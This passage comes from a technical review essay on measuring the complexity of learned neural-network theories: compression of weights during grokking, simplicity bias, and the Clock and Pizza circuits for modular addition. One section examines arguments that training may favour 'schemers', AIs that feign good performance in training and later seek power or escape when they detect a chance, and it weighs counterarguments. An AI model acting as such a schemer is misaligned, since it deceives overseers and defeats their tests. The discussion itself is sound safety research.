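where s is a pattern's share of the total strength in its table. The number e^H is the effective rank. It is 10 for ten equally strong patterns and close to 1 if a single pattern dominates. Penalising H makes the low-rank step of the compressor more effective, and training with noise makes the weights more tolerant of rounding. It is therefore unsurprising that this method gave the smallest compressed sizes. Networks trained with weight decay alone are a fairer test, and they are the ones in which the simpler compressor sometimes missed the fall.

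### Counting linear pieces

An earlier measure doesn't require compressing the weights. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula within each, so its complexity can be measured by counting the regions. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) extends this count to networks with smooth units, where the regions have no sharp boundaries.

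They take two inputs, move from one to the other in a straight line, and check how closely each output follows a straight line too. The result is a score between 0 and 1, averaged over the outputs. The scores for all pairs form a square table. Dividing the sizes of the table's eigenvalues by their total gives shares q that add up to 1, and the linear mapping number is

LMN = 2^S, where S = sum of q × log2(1/q)

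If the inputs fall into c equal groups, with perfect scores within each group and scores of zero between groups, the LMN is exactly c. It is 1 for any purely linear network, however large its weights.

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on a version of XOR with five binary digits. In all three tasks the LMN fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. Over this period the LMN was related nearly linearly to the test loss, whereas the relation between the weight norm and the test loss was more complicated.

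The XOR networks are the most relevant to learned theories. Their LMN rose after they had generalised and then fell a second time, with turning points at about 20 and 15. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks switched between two mechanisms, though they did not inspect the networks to check. One mechanism treats the four pairs of bits separately, which makes 20 cases for five digits. The other treats (0,1) and (1,0) the same way, which makes 15. If the networks did switch, the LMN can distinguish two mechanisms for the same function.

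The LMN has drawbacks as a measure of size. The decline was visible only when the LMN was measured from the first hidden layer to the output. An untrained network is almost linear, so its LMN is low even though it has learned nothing. The LMN also counts linear formulas rather than bits, so a low LMN does not imply a short description. A single formula from the 100 hidden units to the 31 outputs has 3,100 coefficients, while the complete answer table takes only about 4,800 bits.

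### When the rule becomes cheaper than the answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the timing of grokking by a competition between two circuits, one that memorises the training examples and one that follows the rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident outputs with smaller weights. The memorising circuit forms faster, but weight decay favours the more efficient one. Adding training examples makes the memorising circuit less efficient, because it has more answers to store, but doesn't change the efficiency of the rule-following circuit. Above some critical number of examples, the rule-following circuit should be the more efficient of the two, and weight decay should favour it.

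Varma and colleagues confirmed several predictions of this account with one-layer transformers. They observed what they call ungrokking, in which networks that had grokked lost their ability to generalise when training continued on too small a dataset. The change was abrupt near the critical dataset size, and the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size they also found semi-grokking, a delayed improvement that does not reach perfect accuracy.

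The argument has the same form as a two-part code, which compares a fixed quantity with one that grows with the data. For addition modulo 113, each memorised answer takes 6.82 bits, so a 682-bit mechanism would be shorter than the list of answers once there are more than about 100 examples. Networks seem to need many more. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes training on 3,225 sums modulo 127, whose answers take about 22,500 bits to list. Training still ended in a non-generalising solution at a learning rate of 0.005, but the network learned the rule at 0.001 and 0.002. The rule is evidently more complex when implemented by a network than by a programmer, although weight norm and bits are different measures of complexity and the optimiser's settings also affect the outcome.

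Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, come closer to measuring a real code length. For one of their networks, the training penalty was the model part of the variational code described earlier. This network had to find the parity of three bits and ignore 27 others. Its errors fell before its description length did, and it generalised while the description length was falling fastest. When the starting point led to a longer delay before generalisation, the network spent more of its training with low error and high complexity.

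Miller and colleagues also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between inputs. The regression example was contrived, with two training points, three irrelevant inputs, and initial weights that almost ignored the useful input. In both cases, grokking disappeared when Miller and colleagues removed the complexity penalty. The measured complexity of the Gaussian processes is hard to interpret because training changed the prior, and therefore the code, as well as the model. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on non-neural models that grok modular arithmetic.

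However, neural networks may not need a complexity penalty to grok. Miller and colleagues acknowledge work by Kumar and others in which networks grok without one. Kumar and others propose that a network at first behaves as if its internal features were fixed, fitting the training answers by recombining them, and only later learns features suited to the task. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, consider this the most promising theory, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) calls it the prominent explanation. The two accounts are compatible in some cases, since the new features may also be easier to compress. But if grokking can occur without any pressure towards simplicity, a fall in complexity that accompanies it need not be its cause.

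In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated the delay in generalisation on algorithmic tasks. Researchers can therefore compare networks that reached the same rule with and without a long period of memorisation.

### The same features at different sizes

In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues made this comparison for addition modulo 113. They trained networks with 512 hidden units on 70 per cent of the questions and varied only the scale of the initial weights. Networks with large initial weights grokked, while those with small ones learned steadily, without a long delay between fitting the training set and generalising. Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy.

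Both kinds of network represented the numbers as waves of particular frequencies. For each hidden unit, Manning-Coe and colleagues converted the weights into a list of wave coefficients w and calculated

(sum of w⁴) / (sum of w²)²

This measure is 1 if a unit uses a single coefficient, and 1/2 if it uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally. It averaged 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones, so the researchers concluded that the features were the same.

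To measure compressibility, they pruned the smallest weights from each layer and plotted test accuracy against the fraction of weights removed. They defined compressibility as 1/(1 − a), where a is the area under this curve. A network that kept perfect accuracy until it had lost three quarters of its weights, then dropped to zero, would score 4.

The grokked networks were all about equally compressible, while the steadily trained networks were more compressible when their initial weights were smaller. Compressibility increased with training loss but was unrelated to test loss. When Manning-Coe and colleagues made weight decay ten times as strong, they could remove 95 per cent of the weights of some networks with a 5 per cent drop in accuracy.

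This experiment shows that details of training can greatly change a network's compressed size without affecting its accuracy, but it doesn't quite show that one mechanism can have two sizes, which would be a clear counterexample to size as a measure of theory. Although the networks had the same features, the more compressible ones had less sharply tuned units, and in the most compressible ones the wave structure had almost broken down, so these networks may have been using a different mechanism. Raising the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 64 to 200 removed the difference in compressibility, and the grokked and steadily trained networks were then also equally well tuned.

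Changes within a single run may be more informative. Compressibility peaked just after the grokking plateau, at 67 per cent above its final value, then declined as the units became more sharply tuned. The networks became harder to prune as their representation of the rule became cleaner, probably because a wave over 113 inputs has almost no zero weights. A frequency, a height and a phase are enough to describe the whole wave, but pruning only removes individual weights and so cannot use this shorter description. A code designed for waves might have shown the opposite trend.

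Manning-Coe and colleagues also found no relation between compressibility and the local learning coefficient, whereas Urdshals and colleagues found a close one in Pythia. The difference may be due to the compression method. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights, which moves each one only slightly, while pruning may move weights far outside the region that the coefficient describes.

The coefficient does appear to follow grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the coefficient in two-layer networks trained on modular addition, whose hidden units square their inputs. It describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher coefficient to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. Estimates of the coefficient made from the training data tracked the onset of generalisation.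 The theory predicts which solution is preferred but not when training will reach it, because its phase changes occur as the dataset grows, whereas a network groks on a fixed dataset.

Their formula for a typical solution shows what the coefficient counts. With modulus p and K hidden units, up to a certain width, it is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Each unit has 3p weights, one of which is redundant because of rescaling. For p = 113 and 512 units, λ is about 86,500, just under half the number of weights, as in a regular model. Special solutions, such as those with inactive units, can have a lower λ. But Cullen and colleagues' formula for the generalising solution also depends on the width, so two networks that follow the same rule can have different coefficients. The coefficient can therefore help distinguish memorising from generalising in one network, but it does not measure the size of the rule.

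### Estimating program length from small blocks

Another group of researchers tries to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights more directly. A theorem by Leonid Levin states that, up to a constant,

K(x) = log2(1/P(x))

where P(x) is the probability that a randomly generated program prints x. One can therefore run a huge number of very small programs and treat the outputs that appear most often as the simplest. The largest such survey covered more than 26 trillion machines. It is practical only for tiny objects, so the block decomposition method (BDM) cuts a table of 0s and 1s into blocks, usually four by four. It adds up the estimated complexity of each distinct block, plus the logarithm of the number of times the block occurs.

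Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, applied BDM to networks whose weights can take only two values. They trained 200 networks at each of five sizes on shrunken MNIST digits, and compared the training loss with BDM and with the entropy of the blocks, which depends only on how often each block occurs. In the smallest networks, the loss had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.81 with BDM and 0.45 to 0.53 with entropy. In the largest, the correlation was 0.91 with BDM and 0.85 to 0.87 with entropy.

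Sakabe and colleagues think this supports the idea that learning is compression. As with the Pythia results, a shared trend during training could account for much of the correlation, especially since they smoothed all the curves. A bigger problem is that BDM still had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.77 with the loss in their control experiment, where they trained networks on random inputs with random labels. These networks had no law to learn, so the estimate also falls when a network merely memorises. BDM's advantage over entropy did disappear in this control, which they take as a sign that BDM detects real structure in the digits. They concede that BDM turns into a measure of entropy as networks grow.

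Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*. There are only 65,536 possible four-by-four blocks, and a random table of about 2.4 million entries contains 90 per cent of them. In larger tables, the estimate grows mainly through the counts of repeated blocks. Reducing each weight to its sign also discards most of the information in an ordinary network. Their alternative, QuBD, typically rounds each weight to 8 bits, makes a separate table for each bit position, applies BDM to each table and adds the results.

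Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million parameters on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. As the amount of training data increased, test accuracy rose and the QuBD estimate fell. Neither the older form of BDM nor gzip, a file compressor, tracked learning meaningfully. But gzip gave clearer results when they applied it to the separate bit tables, so some of QuBD's improvement probably comes from the tables rather than the survey of small programs.

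QuBD estimates also depend heavily on details of the code. Before rounding, the method clips the most extreme 0.1 per cent of weights. Across 100 trained image models, clipping raised the median estimate for the leading bit from 35 to 89 per cent of the value for random weights. Without clipping, a few very large weights stretch the scale, so most of the others round to similar values and look regular. In one network, reordering the weights changed the estimate by up to 12.5 percentage points.

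A more basic objection to calling this Kolmogorov complexity is that QuBD gives random initial weights the highest scores, although a short program can regenerate them from their seed. A fall in QuBD shows that local patterns in the weights have become more regular, but it does not show that the shortest program for the weights has become shorter.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also followed a network as it grokked addition modulo 97. Their measure changed at a different point in training than other measures did.

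| Measure | Task | Change around generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeMoss and colleagues' compressed size | Four operations modulo 113 | Peaks at memorisation, falls as the network generalises |
| Linear mapping number | Addition modulo 31 | Falls before generalisation, then levels off |
| Size after pruning | Addition modulo 113 | Lowest just after the plateau, then rises |
| QuBD | Addition modulo 97 | Stays high until generalisation, then keeps falling |

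The networks and training settings also differed, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, if all four quantities measured the complexity of the learned rule, one would expect them at least to change in the same direction once the network follows the rule perfectly.

For language models, two measures of description length move in different directions over much of training. In Pythia models, the QuBD estimate for the leading bit stayed almost flat at first and fell once the loss had levelled off. But in Urdshals and colleagues' rounding tests, models from the same family mostly became harder to compress as training went on. Both results can be correct, because QuBD measures regularity in the rounded weights, not whether the rounded network still works. Weights can become more regular and less tolerant of rounding at the same time, so whether training lengthens or shortens a network's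 description depends on the code used.

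## What studies of simplicity bias show

Researchers can avoid choosing a code for the weights by measuring the function the weights compute instead. Those who do this have found a simplicity bias, meaning that a network tends to learn a simple function out of the many that fit its training set equally well. If the bias were strong and general enough, one could predict what a network has learned by finding the shortest account of its data. Some writers on AI safety have reasoned this way about the goals of future systems.

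### Functions computed by random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for simplicity bias in untrained networks. Each network took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 bits records a network's output for every combination, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew the weights at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function came up.

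If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. In fact the frequencies closely followed the formula

probability of the r-th most common function = 1/(88.7 × r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. The most common function would therefore come up about 1 per cent of the time, and if the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple by a measure called Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a compressor finds many repeated patterns in the string of outputs.

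A relative of Levin's theorem predicts this pattern. It says that

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability of the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its complexity, and a and b are constants for the type of network. This is only an upper limit, so a complex function cannot be common but a simple one can be rare. The theorem also does not prove that networks are biased, only what form a bias would take, so the case rests on the sampling. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula and the sensitivity of the output to changes in the input, gave similar results, although they disagree about some functions, such as parity.

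This experiment leaves open whether the bias is what makes trained networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units (tanh is an S-shaped function), in which the bias gets weaker as the spread of the initial weights increases. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and choosing among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with a spread of 1 did significantly better than networks with a spread of 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

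Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If the probability instead falls by a factor of 2^0.8 per bit, a particular 20-bit function is 2^80 times as likely as a particular 120-bit one, but there are 2^100 times as many 120-bit functions. A random network is therefore about a million times as likely to compute some 120-bit function as some 20-bit one.

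Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks computed. They multiplied the probability of each complexity level in random networks by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training set, and the result closely matched the complexities that training produced. Most of the bias in these small networks therefore seems to come from the architecture and the initial weights, not the optimiser. Increasing the spread of the weights or the number of layers also reduced test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although those networks were too large for the full calculation.

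All these results are about the networks' outputs. The weights in the 2018 experiment were all random, so compressing the weight files would have shown little difference between a network that always answered 0 and one that computed something complicated. The results also don't show how a network computes its outputs, because two networks that compute XOR in different ways get the same score.

P(f) is the share of weight space that computes f, so log2(1/P(f)) is a code length for f, of the same kind as the volume-based one in singular learning theory. In the experiments, this length is about 6.5 bits for the most common function. Functions with short codes also have simple outputs, at least when there are only seven inputs.

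### When more data changes the feature

These experiments compare functions that all fit the training data perfectly. The features that a network could use often differ in reliability as well as complexity, and a two-part code predicts which one it should use. Tom Marty and colleagues tested this prediction in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or more. The digit's colour and a watermark also gave clues to the answer. The watermark was a column of 32 pixels with one of a fixed set of random patterns.

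In one experiment the shape of the digit always gave the right answer and the colour gave it 75 per cent of the time. A network that uses a given feature has a total message length of

model bits + N × bits per label

where N is the number of training examples. Colour needs few model bits but leaves 0.81 bits to encode for every label. Shape needs more model bits but leaves nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the colour rule takes 20 bits and the shape rule takes 2,000.

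| Training examples | Total using colour (bits) | Total using shape (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 831 | 2,000 |
| 2,441 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 4,076 | 2,000 |

The two messages are equally long when the saved label bits equal the extra model bits, at N = 1,980/0.811, or about 2,441 examples. With fewer examples, the shorter message uses colour, even though colour is wrong a quarter of the time. If colour were right 90 per cent of the time, each label would need only 0.47 bits given the colour, and the messages would be equally long at about 4,220 examples.

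In a second experiment, the shape predicted the correct label 85 per cent of the time, and the meaning of the colours was reversed in half the images. The watermark showed which meaning applied, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use it. A network that did so could get every label right, so with enough data the shortest message used the watermarks. Such a network would fail on images with new watermarks.

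To estimate the model bits for a feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features, trained networks on the result, and took the area above the final loss in a prequential code. They then trained networks on the original images with training sets of different sizes, and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see which feature each network relied on. They repeated this for features of different reliability and for different numbers of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually and relied partly on both features near the switching point, whereas the theory considers only models that use one feature at a time.

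This is strong evidence that a two-part code can predict which feature a network uses. But "simple" here means quickly learned by this kind of network. The model bits come from the learning curves of networks with the same design and optimiser, so in effect the experiment uses learning curves for single features to predict which one a network will use. The experiment does not show that the weights or the mechanism took more bits to describe after the switch. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining would make complex features easier to learn. The switch would then come earlier, although the digits and the rule would be the same.

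The longer model is not always the better theory either. With more data, the networks in the first experiment switched from relying on a misleading clue to using the digit's shape, which determines the label, whereas those in the second switched from the shape to a memorised list of watermarks.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that tells swans from bears quite well by colour alone, but will then misclassify a polar bear as a swan. The network's theory is short, so a low complexity score would be correct for the network, but it would be little guide to how complicated the difference between swans and bears is.

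To study shortcuts under controlled conditions, Shah and colleagues defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as possible. One dataset had 50 features, each sufficient on its own to separate the classes. One feature needed only a single threshold, while in the other 49 the classes alternated in five bands, so the boundary needed four pieces. Trained networks used only the simple feature. When the researchers randomised it, accuracy fell to chance, and when they randomised the other 49, the outputs hardly changed. Similarly, networks trained on images that paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck used the digit and not the vehicle.

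The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was right only 95 per cent of the time and the complex features were always right. In that dataset the simple feature gave no information about a tenth of the examples, so switching to a complex feature would save about 0.1 bits per example. A network that minimised a two-part code would switch once the number of examples exceeded ten times the number of extra bits needed to describe the model. Either the training sets were smaller than this, or training did not find the shortest code.

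Much of this evidence comes from artificial data. As Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, researchers combined digits with colours or other images because there was no general definition of a feature. Still, the findings probably apply to harder problems too. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if engineers have failed for decades to solve a problem, a simple solution to it most likely relies on superficial features.

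### Different units make different functions simple

The bias also depends on the design of the network. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) sampled random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how rapidly the output varies, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by Lempel–Ziv complexity. Networks of ReLU units computed simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, removed the effect of weight size, and connections that let values skip a layer lowered complexity. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, while adding more units to a layer did not change it.

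They then trained networks on a task related to modular addition. Given a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, the networks had to classify whether its sum modulo M was at most M/2. ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they fitted the training set perfectly and failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted a constant that controls how complex the networks' functions tend to be. Program length cannot explain why ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10 but not for M = 4, because a program for M = 4 is no longer than one for M = 10. However, the output for M = 4 changes more often as the sum increases, and ReLU networks are biased against that kind of complexity.

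In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used a computer search to find better activation functions, the curves that a network's units apply to their inputs. An inner loop trained a network with a given curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out examples. For image classification, the search that started from ReLU ended at a slightly smoothed version of it, with little gain in accuracy. On 16 datasets of tables, which often contain abrupt changes, the new curves closed most or all of the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees.

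The choice of activation function also affected shortcut learning. On images that combined a digit with a photograph, ReLU networks used only the digit, and their accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made the networks use the photograph more, but with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit.

For modular addition, the search produced a wave-shaped activation function. Networks that used it converged about ten times as fast as ReLU networks, and grokking essentially disappeared. A single activation function, optimised jointly for 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 per cent. The law behind each task stayed the same, so a description length based on ease of learning would have changed solely because of the activation function.

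Part of the description had moved into the activation function. Its curve is defined by about 50 numbers, which the search chose to suit the tasks, and the network no longer has to learn the information in those numbers. The choice of activation function thus has much the same role as the choice of programming language in Kolmogorov complexity. On a dataset of house numbers, networks with equally complex functions but different curves had different accuracies, so accuracy also depends on more than the overall level of complexity.

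### Predicting goals from simplicity

Some arguments in AI safety use description length to predict what goals training will produce. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes networks that search for options that score well on an objective represented inside the network. That objective could differ from the one the designers intended. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility of schemers, AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later.

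According to the simplicity argument, almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to perform well in training, so its goal can be very simple. An AI that is not a schemer needs a more specific goal, which takes more bits to describe. If training favours short descriptions, it will therefore tend to produce schemers. Carlsmith discusses this argument but thinks the simplicity advantage is probably quite small.

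The crossover formula shows why even a small advantage might matter. More data displaced the colour rule because that rule made mistakes. A schemer that performs perfectly in training makes none, so it has the same data bits as an honest system and differs only in its model bits. More examples of the same kind therefore never favour one over the other.

The argument works only if a goal has a description separate from the rest of the network. Carlsmith calls this picture a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-achieving engine", and he doubts that human minds are built this way. Without a goal slot, giving a network a simpler goal might mean changing the rest of it too, which could add more bits than the simpler goal removes. It also requires the length that matters in training to be similar to the length of the goal in words. The digit experiments measured how quickly networks learned features,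 and the random-weight experiments measured strings of outputs, but none of the experiments on simplicity bias measured the length of a goal.

Finally, training has to be able to reach the simpler goal. The optimiser makes many small changes, each of which should improve performance. Carlsmith compares this to taking a man who wants to spend time with his family and making tiny changes to his brain until he cares mainly about the distant future. Carlsmith doubts that this would work but does not rule it out, since intuitions about such high-dimensional spaces are unreliable.

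Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this argument and a related one, that schemers are likely because so many goals would lead to scheming. They point out that the same reasoning predicts that networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples and generalised, even though nearly all the functions that fit those examples are wrong almost everywhere else.

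Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a code that gives short codewords to likely outcomes, then calling schemers simple just assumes that they are likely. If it refers to the biases that networks actually have, someone has to show that those biases favour schemers. Belrose and Pope think the biases work against schemers, because networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that it can escape.

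The objection about ambiguity is sound, and the experiments with different activation functions strengthen it. Another of their replies is weaker. They say the simplicity argument implies that a network should memorise its training examples and give a constant answer everywhere else, because a constant is simpler than addition. But such a network also has to store the 992 answers, which takes about 14,200 bits. A rule for addition can be much shorter, so a two-part code would favour the rule.

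Their own prediction also depends on how abrupt a schemer's function would be in a large trained model, which nobody has measured. The bias towards gradual change is well established in small ReLU networks, and Teney and colleagues found a related bias in an untrained GPT-2, which produced fairly repetitive text. But networks can learn abrupt functions when those functions fit the data better, as they do in modular addition.

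Readers commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that one should count weight settings, not functions. A simpler specification leaves more of the weights free, so more settings implement it. The random-weight experiments support this reply, because simple functions took up far more of the weight space than complex ones. Counting weight settings predicts that networks will generalise, so the addition example does not refute this approach. Counting short programs instead may not work, because preliminary work by Musat suggests that the usual random distributions over weights are unlikely to favour the same functions as a random choice of programs.

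Another comment describes a case in which training data distinguished between two goals. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The network learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this, because the two goals then led to different scores. A capable schemer would try to behave well in any such test, so this remedy may work only before a system understands that it is in training.

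Showing that simplicity favours schemers would require estimating how much of the weight space produces schemers and how much produces honest systems with the same training performance, then showing that the optimiser follows those proportions. Nobody has done this for any large model. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, and the experiments on simplicity bias don't support a figure that low either.

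## What the circuits inside networks show

Studies of simplicity bias compare what networks output, so they can't distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs in different ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's weights and internal values to try to work out how it computes its answers. If they can identify the parts of a mechanism, they can count them, and that count might be a better measure of the learned theory's size than the number of bits in the weight file.

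### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much as a clock face shows that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn, so 113 steps always lead back to the start.

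1. For each frequency, the network converts the two inputs a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. The attention and hidden layers multiply and combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle of c. This is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
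4. The network adds up these scores over all frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

For example, the correct answer to 100 + 50 is 37. At frequency 14, leaving out full turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. Their sum is 210.3°, which is also the angle of 37. But 45 is at 207.1°, so its score is almost as high as that of 37. The network's four other frequencies separate the two answers. The table gives the scores, assuming all five frequencies count equally.

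| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than 53, which ties with 21.

The evidence for this account is strong. A sum of five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with that sum lowered the test loss. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

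The account also shortens the description of the network. The weights that convert the 512 hidden units into scores for 113 answers form a table of 57,856 numbers. Given the five frequencies, ten lists of 512 numbers reproduce this table almost exactly. Most hidden units use only one frequency, so only about 1,000 of those numbers should matter much. Naming five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes 22 bits. Most of the remaining description specifies how much each hidden unit contributes, which has little to do with the idea of adding by rotation.

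### Five circuits or one

Earlier studies treated each frequency as a separate circuit, according to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). By that count, this network has five circuits. But one frequency would be enough if the network computed exactly, because 113 is prime, so only the right answer scores 1. The other four raise the right answer's margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer from about 0.002 to 2.4, which protects against small errors. A sixth frequency would leave the method unchanged, adding one circuit to the count but only about 3 bits to the list of frequencies.

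This kind of repetition has no limit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that one formula can produce a modular adder of any width. The formula gives each hidden unit a frequency and two random starting angles, and the unit's input and output weights are cosines that depend on them. As the number of units grows, the network's probability of answering correctly tends to 1, because the errors of individual units average out. A short program with a random seed could generate such a network at any width, while the weight file would grow in proportion to the width.

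*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also found the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one at a time. The main directions in that network's output weights came in six pairs, each with a different frequency. Using six frequencies instead of five doesn't make the network's theory of addition more complicated than the transformer's, so a count of frequencies fails the requirement that simpler theories score lower.

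### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks can also add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Their standard transformer used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. A version with fixed attention, which did not depend on the inputs, learned an algorithm they call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

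The method has a weakness, which is that opposite points have their midpoint at the centre. On the dial, 1 and 7 should give 8, and 2 and 8 should give 10, but both midpoints are in the same place. The two algorithms therefore produce different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor makes the Pizza less confident when a and b are nearly opposite. To test the formulas, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

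This network compensates for the weakness of each Pizza by adding other Pizzas at different frequencies. With one circle it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also found three more circles in its input weights, which gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy on their own and contributed little to the final predictions. They suspect that these circles formed early in training to compensate for the weaknesses of the main three, and that weight decay later made them mostly redundant. So the network could have one mechanism, three or six, depending on whether one counts general methods, the main circles or every circle still visible in the weights.

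It is also unclear which algorithm is simpler. The Clock has the shorter formula, but it requires multiplication, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value exactly but can only approximate multiplication. Attention makes multiplication easier. When Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the networks and the strength of the attention, they found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. So the architecture, like the activation function, helps determine which algorithm is simpler to implement.

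At a more abstract level, the two algorithms may be the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, a group of units with frequency 15 responds to numbers about 59/15, or 3.9, apart. Such a group narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and groups with other frequencies narrow it further. The Clock network had the same structure. On this view, the two networks share one theory and implement it differently, so the number of theories depends on how much detail the description includes.

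### Multiplication in the wrong order

Even the number of frequencies found in a network depends on how one orders the inputs. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime found that they used all the frequencies, which suggested a much more complicated mechanism than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this result was an artefact of listing the numbers in their usual order.

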